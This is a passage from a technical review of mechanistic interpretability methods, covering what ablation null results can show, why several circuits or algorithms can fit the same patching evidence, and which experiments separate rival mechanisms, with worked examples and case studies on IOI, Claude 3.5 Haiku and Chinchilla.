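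The same formula applied to detection rates gives a leftover of 0.36 for the evidence carriers and 0.26 for the gates. More than a third of detection remains without any of the 441,000 carriers. The rest could come from the transcoders' errors, from features that did not meet the criteria for carriers, or from attention. It could also come from other tokens, because Macar and colleagues changed features only at the last token before the model's reply.

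A large effect left over after a removal may come from a parallel route that was already active or from a dormant backup that the removal activated. The experimenter can distinguish the two by measuring what the surviving components contributed before the removal.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for the concept of animacy in four models, then deleted each circuit's connections from the graph and repeated the search on what remained. The second search found no circuit that reproduced a meaningful part of the behaviour in any of the models. The paper takes this as evidence that the original circuit is not one of many equivalent alternatives, but limits that conclusion to this search method and measure.

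The result is good evidence against a second compact circuit that shares no connections with the first, but much weaker evidence about parallel features. If two routes share an essential connection, deleting the first circuit breaks both. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, both feature pairs act through the same attention scores, so deleting connections between heads could not separate them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits made of features have as many alternatives as circuits made of larger components.

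A null result can also depend on how the researcher defines the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compared many independently discovered circuits for IOI and found three connections that seemed essential. Removing them from the circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search for circuits without them found none with more than 80% accuracy. But when the study treated the two name orders as separate tasks, the search found accurate circuits that used less than 3.5% of all connections and none of those three. The earlier failure therefore applied only to circuits that had to handle both orders. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that name mover 9.9 receives different signals for the two orders.

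### What a null result can bound

A null result for one feature shows only that the feature's own effect is too small for the test to detect. Macar and colleagues' ablations of carriers and gates used ten trials for each of 100 concepts. Even if all 1,000 trials were independent, a comparison of two detection rates near 39% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Such a test could show that a single carrier changes detection by less than about 4 points, but not that thousands of such carriers are unimportant together.

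If, on these prompts and with this replacement, little of the behaviour remains after every named feature is removed, then the unnamed features together can't produce much of it there without the named ones. They may still contribute a great deal when the named features are present. In the second softmax calculation, removing one named pair reduces attention to the target from 0.731 to 0.269, so the other pair can't keep most of the head's attention there by itself, even though it supplies half of the target's score.

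The way to catch this is to run the reverse experiment as well, keeping the named features and removing everything else:

| Scores | Remove the named pair | Expected if it acts alone | Keep only the named pair | Expected if it acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair adds 3, rival scores 0 | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Each pair adds 2, rival scores 3 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

In the first row, removing the named pair gives stronger evidence of a second pair, because attention hardly falls. In the second row, keeping only the named pair gives stronger evidence, because the head no longer attends to the target. An analyst who ran only one of these experiments could miss the second pair in one of the two cases.

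Unnamed features can go undetected even when an explanation passes both tests. Two with opposite effects can cancel out on average, although each matters on individual prompts. A feature that matters only in kinds of text that weren't tested will not appear. If the named group is very large, removing it may also damage unnamed routes, and the small remaining effect would then reflect that damage. Removing a random group of features, matched for size and activity, gives an estimate of the damage to expect.

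## When several mechanisms fit the same evidence

A mechanism is identifiable, a term from statistics, if no other candidate would have produced the same measurements. If an experiment measures only the sum of two numbers and finds that it is 10, repeating it more precisely won't show whether they are 5 and 5 or 7 and 3. A researcher needs a different experiment, such as one that measures their difference. Similarly, testing heads one at a time on more prompts gives more precise scores but may not rule out any of the competing mechanisms.

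### Four heads and three rules

Suppose that heads A, B, C and D each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and that the model's answer is also 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. At least three rules would produce this behaviour. The table shows the model's answer under each rule in four experiments:

| The answer is 1 if | Noise any one head | Denoise any one head | Noise A and B | Noise A and C |
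|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two heads output 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At least three heads output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (A or B) and (C or D) output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Noising one head leaves three heads at 1, which satisfies every rule, so the answer stays at 1. Denoising one head leaves only that head at 1, which satisfies none of the rules, so the answer stays at 0. Each head's NIE, PIE and INT are therefore 0, as they would be for a head that did nothing. Noising A and B together in one test, and A and C in another, gives a different pair of answers for each rule.

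These two experiments distinguish the three rules from each other but don't eliminate every other rule. The single-head tests don't show what happens when exactly two heads output 1. Each of the six possible pairs could give an answer of 0 or 1, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the single-head results. Each pair test halves that number, so two tests leave 16 rules, and all six are needed to leave just one.

With $n$ heads there are $2^n$ combinations of clean and contrast values. The two unpatched runs and the single-head tests cover only $2n + 2$ of them. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, that is 54 out of about 67 million. Real heads write vectors instead of 0 or 1, and the logit difference can change by small amounts, so a head that matters will usually have some effect when tested alone. The four-head model is a worst case, but it shows that perfect measurements of each head on its own can leave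 the mechanism undetermined.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. It treats two explanations as incompatible if they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A summary and a more detailed account of the same algorithm would not count as incompatible.

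Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first looked for circuits in the network that compute XOR on their own, then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, testing each match by swapping activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

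Some of these explanations differ very little. For a circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings. In two of them, the first layer computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). These two differ only in whether a later neuron computes the OR of those values or copies the NAND value. The results would differ only if NAND were 0 and NOR were 1, which no input produces. Other readings differ in the threshold that separates activations meaning 0 from those meaning 1. The total of more than 45,000 readings therefore overstates the number of substantially different explanations, though the 85 circuits do use different parts of the network.

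Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The reduction fits the expectation that a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity for alternative circuits.

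Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that transformers trained on large amounts of text may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

### How the test changes the circuit

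In real transformers, some apparent disagreements between circuits come from differences in how researchers test them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the published IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%, meaning that 87% of the model's logit difference remained after ablating everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from one contrast prompt, and whether they treated token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

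Faithfulness scores also depend on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging each pair before dividing gives a faithfulness of 100%, even though the circuit matches the full model on neither prompt. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Miller and colleagues found that per-prompt percentages vary widely on IOI, with a few in the tens of thousands.

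Two circuits can also disagree because they are based on different definitions of the task, and each can be correct for its own definition. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another prompt (resample ablation) therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) breaks the calculation, so the connection belongs in the circuit only when the task is defined with zero ablation. An earlier study tested three search methods that used or approximated resample ablation against the zero-ablation circuit, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

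Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual expectations about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance has no statistical relation to the full model's.
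- **Minimality:** every connection matters more than connections on a random path added to the circuit.

Two compiled circuits passed all three tests. Four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers did worse. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit, which predicts later years, failed all three. Both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they had captured part of how the model does the task.

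The minimality failures bear most directly on whether the evidence identifies a single mechanism. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's without losing much faithfulness, so by that measure the published and trimmed circuits explain the behaviour about equally well. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. They also found that removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the IOI circuit, the same pattern that Vaidyanathan and colleagues observed when ablating heads.

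### Repeating the search

Both 2024 studies mainly tested circuits that others had already found. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search itself to see how much the resulting circuit would change. They first used exact patching on every connection in GPT-2 small and found that a typical connection's effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. With EAP, the gradient approximation, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

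They then drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have that score if they shared about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.799. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable.

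Changing the search settings could matter even more. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections. Their overlap score of 0.086 means they shared only 3. Yet the circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this measure gives almost no reason to prefer either circuit. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, since the score would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

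This instability doesn't prove that the mechanism is unidentifiable, because some of it may come from small samples or approximation errors. Unidentifiability would remain even with unlimited data and exact measurements. Arbitrary selection among the inputs to OR gates may also contribute to the instability. Many of the circuits were also poor explanations of the model, and those from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average. Better search methods might therefore find more consistent circuits. Until they do, the circuit from a single run is weak evidence about exactly which connections the model uses.

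### Patching a direction inside a component

Auxiliary features are directions inside activations, so researchers often test one by patching that direction and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can produce the expected change in output through a route that is inactive in normal runs.

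Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

In a network with three units, suppose the first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, the second can affect the output but is 0 for every input, and only the third carries the value to the output. We run the network on *x* = 1 and patch in the value from a run on *x* = 5, along a direction that weights the first two units equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output, which is twice the second unit plus the third, becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the variation in the first unit to activate the second, while the third stayed at 1. The result looks like evidence that the patched direction carries the value, even though only the third unit does so without the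 patch.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent so that patching it changes the output as intended. On IOI, DAS found a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the positions of the names, even though that MLP contributes negligibly to the published circuit. DAS also found a direction in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that it carries this information. They conclude that patching directions is valid but needs more support than a change in the output, and that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP.

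To detect such directions in MLPs, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that the output weights ignore and check whether the rest still has its effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check rejects correct explanations too. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit alone is plainly right, but 80% of its effect disappears under the check. That figure depends on the length of the part that remains. These are the outputs when patching from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1:

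| Direction | Whole direction | Readable part only | Readable part, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The correct direction does worse than the misleading one without rescaling, but both pass with it. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check doesn't separate the two directions in this network, although rescaling removes the apparent loss, whereas they claim it increases the loss. Because the network has only one output, the readable part of any direction lies along the same line, so the example doesn't show how well the check works in a real MLP.

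Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP directions produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of IOI cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on changes in the logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer. This is a fair reason to doubt that the MLP directions are convincing explanations, but the three-unit network still shows that a perfect patching result can point to the wrong route.

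### Activations that no input produces

The misleading patch in the three-unit network also puts it into a state that no input would produce, because the second unit is always 0 in normal runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such states are for three methods: patching along the average difference between two groups of prompts, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and DAS. It compared patched and natural activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. For all three methods, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other, even when the method produced the right outputs.

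An unnatural state can invalidate an experiment only if the unnatural part of the activation affects the output. Patching the correct third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is also impossible in a normal run because the first and third units should match. This is harmless because the output ignores the first unit. In a transformer, many later components could respond to the unnatural part, so an experimenter who reverses the sign of a feature should check whether any of those components leaves its normal range.

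However, natural activations can't always distinguish between mechanisms. The two readings of the XOR circuit differ only for a combination of values that never occurs naturally, so testing them requires an artificial intervention. That would show what the neuron could compute, but both readings would still predict normal behaviour equally well.

### Alignment maps that can fit anything

Many tests of mechanisms use a framework called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm and an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm counts as a correct description if changing a variable has the same effect as the corresponding change to the activations. DAS searches only for linear alignment maps.

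Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. Intuitively, activations often still contain all the information in the input, so a sufficiently complicated map could use it to calculate any variable the algorithm needs, even if the network never does. A successful test would then show only that the map can calculate the variable, and would provide no evidence about how the network works.

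Limiting the map to linear functions avoids this result but assumes the model represents its variables linearly. If that assumption is wrong, a linear map could miss a mechanism the model uses. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, once nonlinear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy.

The feature experiments on attention heads use fixed directions instead of unlimited maps, so the objection doesn't make them trivial. A head's query, key and value weights also act linearly on the residual stream, apart from normalisation, which is a specific reason to look for linear directions there. But the conclusions still depend on the assumption that those directions match the variables the model uses. Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches with a much simpler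 kind of map, which assigns groups of neurons to logical values.

### When a unique explanation is unnecessary

One reply to all these problems is that several explanations can be acceptable if they agree on the predictions that matter. Méloux and colleagues discuss this reply in their 2025 study of small networks and note that Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds. If the aim is to predict or control a model's behaviour, an explanation that makes this possible may be useful even if others also fit the evidence.

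Suppose an engineer wants to stop the behaviour in the four-head model by removing heads. Under all 64 rules, removing one head fails and removing any three succeeds, so the engineer doesn't need to know which rule is correct to choose between those options. Removing only A and B succeeds under "at least three heads" and under "(A or B) and (C or D)", but fails under "at least two heads", so the engineer must either test that pair or remove a third head.

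The same applies to directions. In the three-unit network, a monitor could read *x* from the first two units as accurately as from the third, because the first unit always equals *x* in a normal run. A researcher could also use either direction to set the output, or stop the copying by removing either one from the activations. Removing the direction shared by the first two units changes the second unit to −*x*/2, which cancels the third unit's contribution. But if the first two units are deleted entirely, the network still copies *x*, while deleting the third makes it always output 0. The two explanations are therefore interchangeable for monitoring and steering, but not for choosing which units to delete.

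The reply therefore requires a researcher to say in advance what the explanation is for, and to check that the surviving explanations agree on what matters for that purpose. Agreement on the original prompts is not enough to justify predictions about new prompts or larger ablations. For example, the two circuits for the greater-than task in Llama had nearly the same error rate but shared only three connections, so a researcher using them to decide where to edit the model would choose very different places. A researcher who has found only one explanation and never looked for others cannot check for agreement at all.

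Méloux and colleagues point out that physics also has coexisting explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different terms but make the same experimental predictions, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient. The three rules for the four heads, however, agree only on single-head tests, and two more ablations would distinguish them.

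## Experiments that separate rival mechanisms

An experiment separates two mechanisms only if they predict different results for it. Suppose that an answer scores 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and that two heads, A and B, both look relevant. They could be related to the answer in at least six ways:

- One route: A writes the answer, and B outputs the same thing on both prompts.
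- Two sufficient routes: both heads write the answer, and either is enough.
- Two necessary routes: the model needs both heads.
- Serial relay: A directs B's attention, and B writes the answer.
- Standing opponent: A adds 2 to the score, and B, whose attention also depends on A, subtracts 1.
- Correlated bystander: A writes the answer. B's output also differs between the prompts, but no later component uses it.

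The table gives the score that each mechanism predicts. The last row gives B's contribution instead.

| Experiment | One route | Two sufficient routes | Two necessary routes | Serial relay | Standing opponent | Correlated bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
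| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Denoise both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A, with B's attention frozen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Noise A in B's queries only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B's contribution as A's signal fades | Stays at 0 | Rises from 0 to 1 | Falls from 1 to 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 | Rises from −1 to 0 | Stays at 0 |

Noising and denoising each head alone distinguishes all the mechanisms except "one route" and "correlated bystander", which give the same results in every patching experiment in the table. These two differ only in whether B's output changes between the prompts, which can be checked by running the model without patching. A feature that describes B's output could therefore predict the answer perfectly without helping to produce it.

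A serial relay can look like two necessary routes if the contrast prompt lacks something B needs. For example, IOI prompts with three unrelated names have no "Mary" for B to copy, so denoising A would give 0 instead of 1. Freezing B's attention at its clean pattern distinguishes the two cases. In a relay, B still attends to the right place and writes the answer without A, but if both heads are necessary, the model still loses the answer. Patching A's signal into B's queries alone then confirms the connection. If A supplied content for B to copy instead of directing its attention, the drop would appear when patching B's values.

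The last row is a graded-dose experiment like those of Ahmad and colleagues, with A as the core and B as the later unit. B's contribution rises whether A and B are two sufficient routes or B is a standing opponent, so a rise alone doesn't identify a backup head. The two cases differ in their starting point, because an opponent lowers the score while A is intact.

The predicted score is 0 in every column when both heads are noised. This row tests the table's assumption that A and B together account for the answer. A score of 0.4 would mean that some third component also contributes. Joint tests become essential with more heads, because three different rules for four heads can predict the same result for every single-head test.

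### Contrast prompts that change one cause

These predictions also assume that the clean and contrast prompts differ only in the cause under study. Take the question about the end of World War II with options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A head that attends to "B" could be using the letter itself, the option's place in the list, or its distance from the end of the prompt. Here is how four changes affect the correct option:

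| Change to the prompt | Letter | Place in list | Distance from end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only the dates 1776 and 1945 | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Relabel the options Q, F and T | Changes | Same | Same |
| Move "(B) 1945" to the top of the list | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Add a neutral sentence after the options | Same | Same | Changes |

Swapping the dates is the most natural way to make a contrast prompt, but it changes all three candidate causes. The other edits separate these causes, though moving the whole option still changes two things, so its effect needs to be compared with that of the neutral sentence.

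The model must also be able to do the task on the altered prompt. If relabelling the options makes it answer at random, a failure to transfer a head's output doesn't reveal what the head represents. An experimenter should therefore measure accuracy on every kind of prompt before patching.

Very small changes to a prompt can also hide part of a mechanism, as swapping the two names does in the IOI task. It's therefore better to use several contrasts that each change one cause than to look for a single best contrast.

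### Interchange interventions

Patching can also test a whole algorithm instead of one component. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a toy example in which a network takes three numbers as input. According to the hypothesis being tested, unit 1 records whether the first number is above 3, and unit 2 records whether the second is. Unit 4 records whether at least one of them is, and this determines the network's answer. The hypothesis also holds that unit 3 and the third number are irrelevant.

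An interchange intervention, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it, runs a model on a base input while setting chosen variables to their values on a source input. For unit 1, it works like this:

1. Choose the base input (2, 1, 7). Neither of the first two numbers is above 3, so the answer is "false".
2. Choose the source input (5, 2, 0), whose first number is above 3.
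3. Change the first check in the proposed algorithm from false to true. The algorithm now predicts "true".
4. Run the network on the base input, but give unit 1 its value from the source input.
5. Compare the network's answer with "true".

If the network still answers "false", the result is a counterexample to the hypothesis under this alignment, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains. Researchers repeat the procedure on many pairs of inputs, and the share of matching answers is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness.

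High accuracy can be misleading because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Suppose each number is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 7. Swapping the first check changes the algorithm's answer only if the base input's second number is 3 or below and the two inputs differ on the first check. Each condition holds half the time, so the answer changes in a quarter of cases. An analyst who mistakenly patched an irrelevant unit would still score 75%. Reporting accuracy separately for the swaps that should change the answer avoids this problem.

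### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the opposite kind of prediction. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should survive every replacement that the hypothesis treats as harmless. One run on the same network goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), whose answer is "true".
2. Unit 4 should have the same meaning on any input where at least one of the first two numbers is above 3. Choose another such input at random, say (7, 0, 4).
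3. On (7, 0, 4), the first check is true and the second false. Choose one random input that agrees on the first check, (6, 1, 2), and one that agrees on the second, (1, 2, 5).
4. Unit 1 should use only the first number, so keep the 6 and take the rest from another random input, giving (6, 7, 3). In the same way, run unit 2 on (4, 2, 0).
5. Run unit 3 on any input at all.
6. Compute unit 4 from these values, and compare the final answer with "true".

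Repeating this many times gives an average loss for the scrubbed network. Researchers compare it with the normal loss to find the share of performance that the hypothesis recovers. Each run makes all the permitted replacements together, so a mistake anywhere in the hypothesis can lower that share.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. A hypothesis about which heads carry the result and how two of them work recovered 88% of performance. Adding a detailed account of the remaining head lowered the figure to 72%. On induction in a two-layer model, the textbook account recovered only 35%. In that account, keys come only from the previous token, and queries and values come only from the current token. Allowing the heads to match three consecutive tokens, along with other changes to the information they could use, raised the figure to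 86%.

A wrong hypothesis can pass the scrubbing test. If the data contained only the numbers 1, 2, 6 and 7, the hypothesis that a unit checks for numbers above 3 would pass even if the unit checked for numbers above 5. A hypothesis can also score too well because it leaves out a component that works against the behavior. If it left out the negative name movers, scrubbing would replace their outputs with ones from unrelated prompts. Removing their opposing effect can make up for other parts missing from the hypothesis.

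Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented that he still considered the measure by far the most reasonable one available. He thought its main contribution was showing how incomplete existing explanations were, and the team stopped working on interpretability partly for that reason. A reply pointed out that explanations of some small models, including one for modular arithmetic, had held up well under the test.

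### Computing an answer or checking agreement

Researchers have used these kinds of evidence to choose between hypotheses in larger models. Kamath and colleagues found the concordance and discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying how it answers whether a banana is yellow and, in a second version, whether it is red. They initially expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour. The alternative was that some heads check directly whether "banana" and the colour word agree.

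Tracing backwards from the answers revealed no clear sign that the model had computed a colour. The features marking the statement as plausible or discordant both received strong input from fairly generic features at "banana". Those inputs differed a little between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The clearest difference was that concordance heads carried the information in the "yellow" prompt, while discordance heads carried it in the "red" prompt.

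QK attribution showed that the interaction between "yellow" and "banana" features raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" had the opposite effects. Changing the colour features only in these heads' queries flipped the answer, so the match between the colour and "banana" controls the answer.

This experiment doesn't entirely rule out that the model had already stored "yellow" at the "banana" token, in which case the heads would be comparing two colours. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the query-key matrices tended to be positive for concordance heads, which favours attention between similar vectors and is consistent with this possibility. Removing any colour information from the keys at "banana" while preserving its other features would test it. If the heads still detected the match, they would not need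 a stored colour.

The arithmetic prompt "18+5=23?" gave a similar result. Features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with the "5" in the question, which raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. When the question had "6" instead, both effects reversed. The model was therefore checking a property that a correct sum should have, and it didn't seem to calculate 23 first.

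Kamath and colleagues needed stronger steering to turn "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads than to turn "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. They haven't established which other properties these heads check, or exactly what information the OV circuits use to favor "Yes" or "No".

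### Induction heads or function-vector heads

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads play a major role in it, even in large models. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) described heads that carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the antonym". Adding this representation, called a function vector, to the model's activations can make it perform the task when the prompt contains no examples.

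Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured induction by how much a head attends to the expected token in a repeated random sequence. They identified function-vector heads with a form of denoising, in which they shuffled the answers in the examples, patched in a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the right answer's probability rose.

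The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score didn't overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. However, the two scores were correlated, and heads in each group were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. An ordinary ablation of induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector mechanism.

Yin and Steinhardt's deciding experiment removed the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. They ablated the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now hurt accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, but ablating function-vector heads still hurt it substantially.

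Much of the earlier disagreement came from the choice of measure. The 2022 work measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters.

The comparison still slightly favours function-vector heads. The function-vector score selects heads by their causal effect on tasks with examples, and the ablations are judged on the same kind of task. The induction score uses only attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by evaluating on different tasks from those used for scoring. Because the induction ablation spares function-vector heads, those heads might also compensate for the missing induction heads. Comparing the damage from ablating both groups at once with the sum of the separate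 effects would test this.

Yin and Steinhardt also left open how the induction and function-vector mechanisms are related. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, so induction may be an early stage of the function-vector mechanism. Or the heads may implement both mechanisms, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt favour the early-stage account because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy, but that account doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

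Other tasks give different results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how models predict synthetic token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems whose answers are all one too high, and found heads that carry the "+1" in a circuit structured like an induction circuit. These heads resemble both kinds of head, so the two categories may not cover every mechanism.

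Function-vector heads can also oppose each other. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, screened heads in three Pythia models for sensitivity to the answers in the examples. The task was to infer a rule and choose between two labels. Some heads, called writers, supported the right answer, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it. These are the changes in the log-probability difference between the right and wrong labels after zero ablation:

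| Setting | Writers ablated | Cancellers ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, threshold and equality rules | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1B, remainder rules | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |

An analyst who tested all the heads in the first row together would conclude that they had no net effect. Removing only the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%, though the model had started out barely better than guessing. The heads' roles also depend on the task. In Pythia-410M, a group of heads that acted as cancellers on one of the rule tasks supported the right answers on antonyms.

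### Content or label in multiple choice

An older comparison of rival explanations shows that changing the prompts can reveal a hypothesis to be only partly right. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They found 32 heads and 13 MLPs that accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance.

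Lieberum and colleagues found that the final heads attended to the answer letters. This ruled out a mechanism they had initially considered plausible, in which the model copies each letter to its answer text and then attends to the text of the right answer. Because a letter comes before its answer text, the vector at the letter cannot contain information about that text. Other heads read the content of the right answer and send the result to the last token, where it shapes the queries of the "correct letter" heads. The content therefore determines which letter these heads output, although they find that letter by its label.

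The next question was what the label heads match. Lieberum and colleagues split each query *q* and key *k* into its average over prompts and the remainder:

$$q \cdot k = \bar{q} \cdot \bar{k} + q_\delta \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$$

Only the last term carried much information about which letter was correct. They compressed these remainders to three dimensions without loss of performance and proposed that the dimensions represent "Nth item in a list". The fact that three dimensions are enough is weak evidence for this interpretation, because any four points fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted.

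Experiments with altered prompts tested the proposal. Changing the separators or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. Token position was also unlikely to be the main signal, because attention patched between prompts of different lengths still worked. The most informative change replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters. The compressed queries and keys then recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so they seem to encode both general list position and something specific to the usual letters.

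Replacing the letters with numbers was less informative, because the model did badly on those prompts before patching. Lieberum and colleagues also didn't explain how the earlier heads recognise the right content.

In Chinchilla, the constant part of the query carried little information about the right answer, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it already favoured options marked as correct. The two models may solve the task differently, so a mechanism found in one would still need to be tested in the other.

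### Controls

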